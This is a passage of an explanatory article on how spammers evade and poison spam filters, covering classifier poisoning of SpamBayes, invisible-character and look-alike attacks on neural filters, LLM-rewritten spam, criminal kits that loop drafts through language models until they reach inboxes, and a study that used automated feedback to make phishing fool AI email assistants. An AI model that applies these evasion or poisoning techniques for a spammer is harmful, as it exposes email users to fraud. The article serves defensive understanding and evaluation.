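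The spammer moves first and looks for the cheapest disguise that will fool an ordinary naive Bayes filter. If it costs more than 20 points, the spammer sends the message unchanged. The filter's designer can work out the same disguises. When a message x′ arrives, the improved filter therefore considers every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | disguised spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all such x.

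The sum also includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A spammer trying to add as few words as possible stops once the message passes the filter, so disguised spam tends to land just on the legitimate side of the old threshold. The improved filter can assign messages there a higher probability of being spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows the results with a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail.

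| What the spammer does | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Adds words at equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The improved filter wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message in any of these tests, compared with two for naive Bayes. Its results depend on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer knows the details of the original filter. Lowd and Meek considered this unrealistic. The filter was not designed for a spammer who adds more words than necessary, perhaps to be safe.

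Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns repeatedly, with the spammer adding words each time, and the game never settled. Once the spammer had used a good word heavily, the retrained filter treated it as a sign of spam, so the spammer dropped it. The word then became rare in spam, and the filter again treated it as a sign of legitimate mail. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both well above that of plain naive Bayes.

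### Making a filter block legitimate mail

The same retraining lets attackers damage the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes with emails that contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Users would correctly label these emails as spam, and the filter would then count every word in them as having appeared in spam.

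A few such emails can do a lot of harm. Suppose a filter's training data has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a certain word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 25 of the legitimate ones. The ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail is 0.2. If an attacker adds 101 spam emails that all contain the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and the ratio rises to about 4.2. The filter now counts the word as evidence of spam, and the same happens to thousands of other uncommon words at once.

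In the experiment, the attack emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. When these emails made up 1 percent of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36 percent of legitimate email. But a provider could easily notice the attack emails by their size. At 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

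A focused attack needs shorter emails because it aims to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use, like the names of the competitor's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues used 300 attack emails against a SpamBayes filter trained on 5,000 messages. When they guessed 30 percent of the words in each target email, the attack changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the 20 targets.

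Their main defence tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains small versions of the filter with and without the email, and rejects the email if it causes many more mistakes on other mail. The test caught every email with a dictionary's worth of words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it requires several extra training runs for every email. It also failed against the focused attack, whose damage appears only when the target message arrives.

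Another defence recalculates the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" after each round of training, since poisoning raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate email. This kept legitimate messages out of the spam folder, but even when only 1 percent of the training mail was poisoned, SpamBayes labelled almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

Poisoning can also help spam get through. Graham-Cumming fed spam messages to a filter, each containing a single made-up word, and this diluted the evidence from every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, so the method has little practical use.

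It is unclear whether spammers ever poisoned filters to block legitimate mail. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) described a similar attack four years before Nelson and colleagues did. In *interesting paper* (2008), a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason reported not having seen spammers use it. Most spammers want their own messages delivered and have less to gain from blocking someone else's.

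### Moving the words into a picture

Image spam puts the sales pitch in a picture, so the classifier has almost no text to analyse. In 2003 Graham thought the trick had failed, because filters could recognise the spam from the code that displayed the picture, especially the web address in that code. But Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) reported that image spam had grown from about 10 percent of all spam to between 30 and 40 percent within a year, and that many filters were almost ineffective against it.

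To catch spam that put its text inside images, *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* proposed using optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into characters, and passing the result to an ordinary text classifier. But OCR was slow and often inaccurate. Spammers made it even less accurate by distorting the letters and placing them on uneven backgrounds, as *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image* describes, though people could still read the text.

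Spammers also added random noise to each picture so that a filter couldn't simply block exact copies of known spam. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* describes a way around this without reading the text. The system uses conventional methods to catch some of the pictures, then looks for others that closely resemble them, since noise changes the file but leaves the overall picture much the same. The false positive rate was below 0.001 percent. The system depends on conventional methods to catch the first examples of each new design.

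### Why senders and links came to matter more

Good words and pictures both work because spammers can easily change the wording of an email. Graham noted in 2003 that about 95 percent of the spam he received contained a link, and called the link the hardest part for a spammer to change, since it has to lead the reader to the seller. He proposed a shared list of sites advertised in spam, so that one user's report could help protect everyone else. Such a list works just as well whether the sales pitch is written neutrally, padded with innocent words or hidden in a picture.

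Evidence about the sender had also helped from the beginning. Using words alone, Sahami and colleagues' filter caught 94.3 percent of junk mail, and 97.1 percent of what it flagged was junk. They then added about 35 phrases and 20 other features, including the type of domain the sender used and whether the message came through a mailing list. The figures rose to 98.3 and 100 percent, with nearly all of the improvement coming from the 20 other features. The test had only 251 messages, so the perfect score means little by itself.

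How a provider combines this evidence with the text also matters. Suppose a link to a known spam site has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the filter multiplies that ratio by the words' ratios, a spammer can cancel it by adding five more words with ratios of 0.2 each. A provider can prevent this by checking senders and links separately and blocking the worst ones regardless of the message's text.

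Large mail providers have said little about when or why they changed the balance, but companies that sold filters were already moving in this direction in 2006. UPI (2006) reported that one of them, Commtouch, was developing a service that scored the addresses of sending computers. The service would let through mail from addresses with a good reputation, and users could limit or block the rest. Shared mail services were a problem for this approach from the start. Nearly 4 percent of the spam Commtouch tracked came from Gmail addresses, which filters could not block outright because many legitimate users had them too.

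## How do misspellings and invisible characters mislead filters built on neural networks?

A neural filter can use word order and context, unlike the word-counting filters of the early 2000s. But it still has to convert the text into numbers first, and a spammer can disrupt that step by changing a single character. Graham's filter learned to treat "V1agra" as a sign of spam, but a filter can only learn this about spellings that appeared in earlier messages, and a spammer can use a new spelling in every message.

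### How one character changes the tokens

A neural filter splits a message into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. It learned these vectors in training, so the vector for "funding" reflects the emails in which that word appeared. Some filters have one token for each word in a fixed vocabulary and replace every other word with a single "unknown" token, so "fundng" and a rare surname become the same input.

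Newer models usually split words outside their vocabulary into shorter pieces, down to single characters if necessary. This avoids most unknown tokens, but the pieces of a misspelled word may have little to do with its meaning. A common word such as "funding" may be a single token. If a spammer puts an invisible character in the middle of it, the recipient still reads "funding", but the model may receive "fun", a token for the strange character, and "ding".

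A word can have too many variants for a filter to learn them one at a time. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 invisible characters that an attacker could use. "Funding" has six gaps between its letters, so inserting one such character gives 6 × 24 = 144 versions that look the same. If each gap can hold either nothing or one of the 24 characters, the number of altered versions is 25⁶ − 1, or about 244 million.

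Bad Characters, an attack that Boucher and colleagues published in 2021, used four kinds of change that readers can hardly notice:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen.
- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, replace a letter with one from another alphabet that has the same shape.
- Reordering characters, which exist for languages written from right to left, make text appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
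- Deletion characters, such as a backspace, can hide a letter that is still in the stored text.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used this attack against software that checks claims against evidence. The altered words became unknown tokens or were split into the wrong pieces, and they were often the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) swapped letters for similar-looking ones and found that neural models performed substantially worse on several tasks, while human readers had little or no trouble. An attacker who knows which characters look alike can do this without knowing the language.

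### Choosing which words to change

Changing every word would make a message hard to read, so an attacker looks for the few words that affect the filter's decision most. A common way is to replace each word in turn with an unknown token and see how much the spam score F falls:

importance of word i = F(message) − F(message with word i replaced).

In an invented example, a filter gives "Get business funding today" a spam score of 0.96. The score falls to 0.60 without "funding", 0.85 without "business" and 0.94 without "today". The attacker misspells "funding" first, because removing it lowers the score the most (by 0.36), and misspells "business" only if the filter still blocks the message.

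DeepWordBug (2018) combined such a ranking with small changes to letters. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, it cut a classifier's accuracy on a set of spam and company emails from 99 to 40 percent. TextFooler (2019) ranks words in a similar way but replaces them with synonyms, and checks that the sentence keeps roughly the same meaning. A spelling checker can't undo its changes, because the new words are spelled correctly. Bad Characters generates many altered versions of a text without ranking its words, keeps those that most reduce the score for the correct answer, and alters them again, up to a limit on the number of changes.

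All of these searches are easiest when the filter returns a score. Mail providers don't give senders a score, so a spammer would have to search for changes that fool a substitute model and hope they also fool the provider's filter.

### Six neural filters under attack

Hotoğlu and colleagues compared six filters under the same attacks:

- a dense network, which is the simplest design;
- a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words;
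- an LSTM, which processes a message in order and keeps a running memory of it;
- an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives some words more weight than others;
- a transformer, the design behind modern language models, trained from scratch;
- DistilBERT, a small transformer that had already learned from a large amount of general text.

The researchers trained them on three public collections: SpamAssassin, with about 9,400 emails, Enron, with 33,700, and TREC 2007, with 75,400.

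They also proposed two faster ways to choose words, both of which took less than a minute, while replacement took hours. In the first, called spam weights, the attacker feeds each word to the LSTM on its own and records the spam score. Ranking the words of 1,000 messages by replacement takes about 200,000 queries if each message has 200 words. With spam weights, scoring a dictionary of 20,000 words takes 20,000 queries, and the attacker can reuse the scores for every message. The second method uses the weights from an attention layer. The researchers describe the whole study as black-box, but attention weights are available only inside a model, so an outsider would have to take them from a substitute model.

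The table shows accuracy on the Enron emails when the words to attack were chosen by their spam weights. The attacks changed 3 percent of the words, and the character attacks altered 30 percent of the letters in each chosen word. The sentence attack added a legitimate-looking sentence to spam and a spam-like sentence to legitimate email.

| Filter | No attack | Unknown token | Word deleted | Synonym | Letters inserted | Letters swapped | Sentences added |
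|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 55% | 65% | 96% | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| Dense | 98% | 81% | 80% | 97% | 79% | 90% | 60% |
| CNN | 99% | 89% | 78% | 97% | 77% | 88% | 58% |
| LSTM with attention | 99% | 76% | 80% | 97% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Transformer | 97% | 86% | 86% | 97% | 85% | 90% | 54% |
| DistilBERT | 97% | 55% | 81% | 94% | 64% | 73% | 69% |

A spammer can't type an unknown token, but a bad enough misspelling has the same effect on a filter that works with whole words. The LSTM probably did so badly because the spam weights came from an LSTM. DistilBERT has a quite different design but did equally badly on unknown tokens, so the choice of words transferred well to it. The transformer coped best with changes to words and letters but worst with added sentences.

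The ranking also depends on how the attacker chooses words. With the replacement method, inserted letters lowered DistilBERT's accuracy to 81 percent, while the other five filters stayed at 90 percent or above. Spam weights were the most damaging method overall.

Replacing words with synonyms barely affected any filter, but this is weak evidence that filters can withstand such attacks, because many of the chosen words had no synonym in the researchers' resources and stayed as they were. TextFooler would instead keep trying other words until the filter changed its answer. The character attacks were effective but made messages hard to read. With 30 percent of its letters changed, "localhost" became "lclhst" or "loscahblhost", and few people would reply to an offer written like that. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to check whether an altered message still works as spam.

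The published counts also make it hard to tell which kind of mistake the filters made. The abstract of Hotoğlu and colleagues' journal version says that word and sentence attacks markedly increased missed spam. But judging by the class sizes in the detailed results, the LSTM flagged 3,006 of 3,247 legitimate emails after the unknown-token attack and missed only 3 spam messages, which wouldn't help a spammer. The transformer appears to have missed 85 percent of spam when the researchers added sentences only to legitimate email, though that change shouldn't affect how it classifies spam. Some labels are probably swapped. DistilBERT's result for added sentences also matches one of the dense network's results in every count, so it may be a copying error. The accuracy figures don't depend on which class is which, but they don't measure the share of spam that reached an inbox.

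In the last test, the filters trained on Enron mail classified 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. Five of the six filters were right between 32 and 46 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. DistilBERT, the sixth, was right 71 percent of the time. It caught 98 percent of the spam but also flagged 56 percent of the legitimate emails.

The training data may explain much of this. The legitimate Enron emails came from the employees of one company, and the spam came from four other sources. A filter can score 99 percent on this collection partly by recognising how that company's staff wrote, which doesn't help it filter anyone else's mail. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can disguise a particular spam message by rewriting it.

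### Invisible characters in a real phishing campaign

Criminals were using invisible characters before most of this research. *Fall of Giants* reports that in late 2018 the security company Avanan found phishing emails with zero-width characters inside their links. The characters got the links past the protections in Microsoft's Office 365.

A far larger campaign began using the trick in February 2026, and Microsoft found it by accident while looking for emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants. Attackers can write such instructions in the Tags block, a set of Unicode characters that most software doesn't display. Microsoft's rule for detecting these characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day.

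The messages offered business loans and credit lines and contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". A rule that searches for the exact word would miss it, and a neural filter might receive unfamiliar tokens.

The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. It almost stopped every weekend, as automated bulk mailings often do. The daily volume had fallen by about 80 percent by late March, and the heavy use of invisible characters ended after 15 May. The campaign had started before it used these characters, and it continued without them.

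The sender combined the invisible characters with other methods. On 9 February the messages came from 148 domains with names made up of words like "capital", "boost" and "funding". The sender relayed them through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing company. Its servers have a good reputation and its tracking links replace the sender's own, which can make reputation checks on senders and links less useful. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system classifies messages the same way with or without invisible characters, and treats heavy use of the characters as suspicious.

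Microsoft says its filter flagged over 99 percent of the messages using layers that did not depend on the invisible characters, including reputation checks on senders and links, authentication and text classifiers. The figure comes from the company that sells the filter, and 1 percent of the peak volume is about 24,000 messages a day, so some may still have got through. Microsoft also doesn't report how many would have got through without the trick, so it's impossible to tell whether the characters helped the sender.

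The invisible characters made the campaign easier to recognise. Ordinary email almost never contains characters from the Tags block, so their presence is strong evidence of abuse. About 96 percent of the messages the signature matched belonged to this campaign, and most of the rest came from security products and personal mailbox providers.

### Cleaning up the text

The simplest defence is normalisation, which converts the text to a standard form before any rule or model analyses it. Deleting the invisible character makes "funding" a single familiar word again. Look-alikes need a table that maps each character to the letter it resembles, because ordinary Unicode normalisation leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of the same tricks in computer code, notes that the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for character codes, publishes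 such tables.

Some of these characters have legitimate uses. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales consist of a black flag followed by invisible characters from the Tags block that spell out a code for the country. The first version of Microsoft's signature matched emails that contained these emojis, and deleting the invisible characters would turn all three into the same black flag. Persian uses a zero-width character to separate parts of a word. Mapping every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one would ruin Russian text. A provider can avoid most of this damage by normalising a copy of each message for the filter and delivering the original. The provider still needs exceptions if it treats the characters themselves as a warning sign.

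A filter can also work from what the recipient sees. Microsoft can render a message as a picture and use optical character recognition to extract the visible text. This handles invisible characters and reordering without a list of forbidden characters, because the picture shows only the text as displayed. It doesn't correct a visible misspelling such as "fundng".

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting the spelling would help detect phishing emails. The basic cleaning removed digits, special characters and very common words. The fuller version also split run-together words and corrected misspellings by changing up to two characters. Deleting the digit from "acc0unt", for example, leaves "accunt", which is one letter away from "account".

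The researchers altered about 500 phishing emails to fool classifiers, then cleaned the text and classified it again. Basic cleaning let a logistic regression model catch 16 percent of the emails that had fooled it after being altered with DeepWordBug. A model trained and tested with spelling correction caught 94 percent.

These figures count only the emails that initially fooled each model, and spelling correction also changed how many did. The table instead covers all the phishing emails that a small neural network caught before the attack, and gives the share it missed after the attack and cleaning. The other three attacks also change letters, and the researchers' own attack includes look-alike characters.

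| Attack | Missed with basic cleaning | Missed with spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 57% | 11% |
| The researchers' own attack | 47% | 10% |
| TextBugger | 35% | 35% |
| Pruthi | 6% | 6% |

Spelling correction helped greatly against two of the four attacks but not against the others. Before correction, TextBugger fooled the network trained on corrected text 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the other network, probably because the first had seen few misspellings in training. Correction then allowed the first network to classify many of these emails correctly, but only enough to match the other network. TextBugger also changed more than half of the words, so the messages would have looked very odd to a recipient.

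Spelling correction also raised the same network's false positive rate from about 3.6 to 5.5 percent, though the network caught 93 percent of unaltered phishing emails instead of 90 percent. Correction can change names and technical terms into other words, and it discards the evidence that a misspelling provides. Kulal and colleagues ran each attack before applying the correction. An adaptive attacker would include the spelling checker in the search and keep only the misspellings that the checker fails to repair or turns into the wrong word.

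### A filter without a vocabulary

Google took a different approach with RETVec, which it introduced in 2023 and uses in Gmail. RETVec represents each character by the binary form of its Unicode number, so it needs no fixed list of words or word pieces. A small neural network then turns the characters of a word into one vector. Google trained this network to give a word and its misspelled versions similar vectors, so the spam classifier that receives them can treat "fundng" much like "funding", even if nobody has used that spelling before.

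When Google replaced the previous method in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec, it reported a 38 percent improvement in spam detection and 19.4 percent fewer false positives. The classifier also needed 83 percent less computation on Google's AI chips. These figures are relative to the old classifier, so without its error rates we can't tell how much spam still gets through. But they come from a working mail service, and encouragingly, both kinds of error fell, which did not happen with spelling correction. RETVec works on the spelling of words, so it would not stop an attacker who uses correctly spelled synonyms.

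### Training on attacks and combining filters

A provider can also add altered messages to the filter's training data. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested how far this protection extends. They studied text messages instead of email, but their work is unusually realistic because it covers products that people use. They sent spam from a newly registered phone number to three messaging apps with built-in filters. Because the number had no history, the filters had to judge the text alone. The researchers also tested three online spam-detection services and several downloadable models.

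The researchers used only changes that survived delivery over a real phone network, including some of the invisible ones. Every system they tested missed more than 5 percent of spam even without an attack, and altered messages fooled all of them to some degree.

They then trained their own models on some attacks and tested them on others. Protection against one type of misspelling carried over almost completely to similar types, but it carried over poorly to changes in the underlying character codes, such as look-alike letters. Training a filter on misspellings like "fundng" does not teach it that a Cyrillic letter can stand for a Latin one. Normalisation can deal with look-alikes directly, so it complements this kind of training.

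Salman and colleagues got better results by combining models that split text into tokens in different ways. A character that breaks up a word for one model may leave it intact for another. The most effective version labels a message as spam even if only a minority of the models flag it.

Blocking a message when any one of several models flags it catches more altered spam but also causes more false alarms. Suppose three models each miss 20 percent of altered spam and wrongly flag 1 percent of legitimate messages, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to block a message, the group misses only 0.8 percent of the spam but wrongly flags about 3 percent of legitimate messages. If two flags are required, it misses 10.4 percent of the spam and wrongly flags 0.03 percent of legitimate messages. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The researchers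 recommend different settings for different traffic, with more caution about blocking where people expect bank messages and one-time passcodes.

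## Does spam rewritten by a language model get past filters?

A language model can disguise spam by rewriting it in ordinary prose, without the misspellings and invisible characters that can give it away. In 2003, Graham expected that this would work but would require AI. Rewriting now costs a fraction of a cent per message. In experiments, it has worked well against some filters that judge only the text, but much less well when the filter also had evidence about the sender.

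### Why rewriting is harder to catch than swapping words

Replacing one word in a spam message removes only one piece of evidence. Suppose a naive Bayes filter starts with even odds that a message is spam, and the message contains ten words that are each twice as common in spam as in legitimate email. The odds of spam are then 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Replacing one of those words with a neutral synonym halves the odds to about 500 to 1. But if a language model rewrites the whole message and replaces all ten with words that are each 0.9 times as common in spam as in legitimate email, the odds fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 to 1, and the message looks legitimate.

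Rewriting also changes features that a neural filter can use, such as sentence length, word order and tone. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared phishing emails with legitimate ones using cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are more alike. Phishing written by commercial language models was closer to legitimate email than older phishing was. Some of that difference may be due to age, since one of the older collections dates from 2005.

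The spammer still needs the recipient to do something, such as open a link, pay an invoice or reply with a password. Rewriting can make this request more polite or less direct but can't remove it. Rewriting also doesn't change the server that sends the message or the site a link leads to.

### What the 74 percent figure measures

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo tone down old spam messages while keeping the links, then ran the new versions through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. According to the abstract, SpamAssassin classified up to 73.7 percent of the rewritten messages as legitimate.

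That figure depends on how the researchers handled the headers, the lines of an email that record the sender, the date and technical details of its delivery. One set of messages kept the original headers, apart from anonymised addresses and a new date, and another had only the basic ones, such as the sender, recipient and subject. The researchers then rewrote only the messages that SpamAssassin had caught, since the others already got through.

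| | Original headers | Basic headers only |
|---|---|---|
| Spam missed before rewriting | 904 of 2,361 (38%) | 1,902 of 2,091 (91%) |
| Caught spam that passed after rewriting | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |
| Caught spam that passed after word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |

Without most of the headers, SpamAssassin missed 91 percent of the spam even before the language model rewrote it. The 73.7 percent is a share of the few messages it still caught, mostly because of their text. Rewriting that text removed most of the evidence against them. When the headers were present, SpamAssassin caught more than 90 percent of the rewritten spam, because the headers still counted against it.

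Josten and Weis also report that 95.8 percent of the spam with basic headers was classified as legitimate after the whole process. SpamAssassin had already missed 91 percent before any rewriting, so rewriting added about 5 percentage points. The same calculation for spam with the original headers gives a rise from 38 to 43 percent.

The success rates also exclude messages that GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite, which were 19 percent of those with original headers and 24 percent of the others. Counting these refusals as failures lowers the rates to about 8 and 56 percent, respectively.

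The spam was almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis acknowledge that its age and the choice of filter might explain some of their results. They used SpamAssassin's default settings and don't report training it on a particular user's mail. Such training had been the main strength of Graham's filter. Their experiment is good evidence that rewriting can defeat a filter that has little information besides the text, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of rewritten spam would reach a real inbox.

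The comparison with word replacement is more informative, because both methods started with the same spam that the filter had caught. The researchers took a list of more than 750 typical spam words and replaced each with a milder alternative. This hardly ever got spam past the filter, although a spammer who tested words against the filter, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did, would probably have done better.

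Rewriting cost 0.17 cents per message, and a spammer can send one version to thousands of people. The rewritten messages kept most of the original meaning, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. But nobody tested whether readers would still respond to the toned-down messages.

### A small test on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, tested complete commercial filters. They used GPT-4o to write 63 new phishing emails, rather than rewriting old ones, and sent them to accounts at three providers. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* gives the results:

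| Provider | Phishing emails that got through | Legitimate AI-written emails flagged as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 10% | 58–66% |
| Gmail | 86% | not given |
| Outlook | 96% | 0% |

Yahoo's filter flagged most of the legitimate emails too, although the university describes it as robust. The filter was only about one and a half times as likely to flag a phishing email as a legitimate one. Something both groups shared, such as the sending account or the writing style, may have triggered it. Outlook flagged almost no emails of either kind.

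With only 63 emails, sampling error alone means Yahoo's true blocking rate for such messages could be anywhere from about 80 to 96 percent. The uncertainty is larger if many of the emails came from the same account, because that account's reputation with the provider would affect all of them. To attribute the misses to the language model, we would also need to know how often filters blocked human-written phishing from the same accounts.

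Hotoğlu and colleagues cite a figure that Gmail blocks 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, which looks very different from the Gmail result here. Both could be true, because most spam comes in bulk from senders with bad reputations, and a provider can block it without relying much on the text. A few dozen new messages from an account with no bad history are much harder to filter, and they resemble a targeted attack more than a mass mailing.

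Opara and colleagues also built a stylometric detector, which classifies text by measurable features of its style. It used 60 features, including the number of commands such as "click" and "verify", how many clauses the sentences contained, and how often the writer used the first person. The best version was right 96 percent of the time on a very small dataset from a single language model, but the detector did much worse when other researchers tried it on different emails.

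### The same message, rewritten in different ways

That later test is part of *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 56 studies that Chen, Wu and colleagues published in 2025 and have since updated with newer models. They ran ten publicly available phishing detectors, including SpamAssassin and the stylometric one, without retraining any of them.

They scored the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms:

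MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN is the number missed, TN is the number of legitimate emails passed, and FP is the number wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. A detector that catches 90 of 100 phishing emails and wrongly flags 10 of 100 legitimate ones scores 0.8. Yahoo's results in the Teesside test would score only about 0.3 with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails.

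Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on phishing written by language models than on human-written phishing. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But the two kinds of phishing came from different datasets, so other differences between the datasets may explain some or all of the drop.

A second test avoided this problem by rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. The table gives five detectors' scores on the results of two of these methods. One mainly replaced words with synonyms, while the other let a language model rewrite fairly freely as long as it kept the names and other details consistent.

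| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Opara and colleagues' stylometric detector | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Free rewriting made the first three much less accurate, and ScamLLM became useless. SpamAssassin instead did better against free rewriting, so even here the result depends on the filter. The stylometric detector, which had scored 96 percent in its own test, was no better than guessing.

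Chen and colleagues compared the freely rewritten phishing messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with those they caught. The missed messages were less likely to mention logging in or an account, by more than 35 percentage points. They were also less likely to explicitly ask the reader to submit information, by at least 31 points, and to use openly urgent language, by about 15 points. The rewritten messages still had the same purpose but expressed it less directly. These differences are only correlations, but they fit the idea that these detectors depend heavily on stock phrases.

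Each detector's catch rate also varied significantly with the language model that wrote the phishing, even though all six models were given the same instructions. SecureNet caught only 7.4 percent of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while the stylometric detector caught 87.8 percent. But the stylometric detector's overall score on that test was 0.20, probably because it also flagged many legitimate emails. SecureNet scored 0.64 on phishing from two other models, Llama and Ministral.

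Part of the reason may be that the models phrase requests differently. Direct instructions to visit a link or page appeared in 37 percent of GPT-5.4's messages and 84 percent of Gemini's. A developer who tests a filter on only one model's output could therefore badly misjudge how well it works on other models' output.

These detectors are mostly open-source tools and research models that judge text. Large mail providers also have sender histories and user reports, which Chen and colleagues could not include. Their results measure how fragile the text evidence is, and a provider with other good evidence might still block many of the messages these detectors missed.

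### Kits that test delivery and try again

Criminals now sell software that tests drafts on real filters, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did, and helps rewrite the ones that land in the spam folder.

*SpamGPT* (2025), by the security company Varonis, describes a $5,000 kit of that name that the company found on underground forums. The kit resembles the software marketing departments use for email campaigns and includes an AI assistant that drafts phishing messages and subject lines. It can send test messages to the operator's own accounts and check whether they reached the inbox. If they didn't, the operator can change the text or switch mail servers before starting the full campaign.

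TheMailer, a kit that sellers have advertised since March 2026, automates the rewriting. According to TechRadar's *While attackers use AI to create better phishing lures*, its "Inbox Loop" uses a language model to revise any test message that lands in spam, then resends it. It can prepare separate versions for Gmail, Microsoft and other providers, and has an option to remove signs of machine writing. The kit costs $3,000 to $6,000 and connects to six commercial AI services, including Claude and ChatGPT, through the operator's own accounts.

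InboxPrime AI, a similar kit, checks messages before sending them and works through live Gmail sessions. Abnormal AI, another security company, examined logs in which the kit changed the display name on each Gmail account before sending.

Advertisements, screenshots and logs document these features, but not their results. SpamGPT's seller guarantees delivery to inboxes at Gmail, Outlook, Yahoo and Microsoft 365. Varonis took this to imply that the developers had tuned the kit to get past those services' filters, but reported no delivery rate. TechRadar doesn't give one for TheMailer either. It reports that the advertisement had more than 24,000 views and that a screenshot showed a list of 145,133 email addresses, mostly at Japanese businesses and universities. These figures don't show how many people bought the tool or whether any message arrived.

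Sophos surveyed AI tools on criminal marketplaces in 2026 but says it did not validate the sellers' claims. Varonis examined the text from another kit, Bluekit, and found that it had a usable structure but needed editing before anyone could send it, according to Techzine's *Bluekit combines AI and phishing in a new all-in-one platform*.

Using AI has made some criminals' phishing worse. Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told a conference in November 2026 that one established group's messages had declined in quality since it began using AI. The text often didn't match the subject line or the attachment, and some messages were blank. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, Larson calls the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Unlike the sellers' promises, this evidence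 comes from real campaigns. But Proofpoint can only study attacks that somebody noticed, and careless attacks are easier to notice.

The closest published experiment to TheMailer's loop had a different target, AI assistants that handle a user's email. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) first tested six assistants on phishing emails from old public collections, and all six handled every email safely. It then used a language model to revise the instructions for writing phishing emails, keeping a revision only if it made the targeted assistant perform worse. Four assistants became much more vulnerable, while those built on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little.

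This shows that automatic feedback can find weaknesses that old test emails don't reveal, but it is only indirect evidence about spam filters. Tan and colleagues could measure exactly how often an assistant failed, while a kit can detect only which folder a test message reached. A message that reaches a test account's inbox may also be filtered later, when thousands of copies arrive from the same servers and the first recipients report it.

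### Training filters on AI-written mail

Kulal and colleagues cite one study in which a filter's accuracy fell from 96 to 78 percent on spam that ChatGPT had written. A provider can add rewritten spam to a filter's training data, as Lowd and Meek did with disguised spam in 2005. In another study that Kulal and colleagues cite, training on altered messages raised a phishing classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.2 to 91.7 percent.

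Eze and Shamir (2024), in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, found that classifiers could identify AI-written phishing with high accuracy, but only after training on examples of it. The AI-written emails differed in style from both ordinary email and human-written phishing. Eze and Shamir still advised against deleting suspected emails automatically, since even an accurate classifier would delete some valid ones.

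This training helps most against language models and rewriting methods that resemble those in the training data. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a developer would need examples from many models and would have to keep adding new ones. A spammer can switch models in a few minutes, and TheMailer offers a choice of six services. Retraining is still worthwhile because users label much of the new spam that providers constantly receive, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

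### Legitimate email is machine-written too

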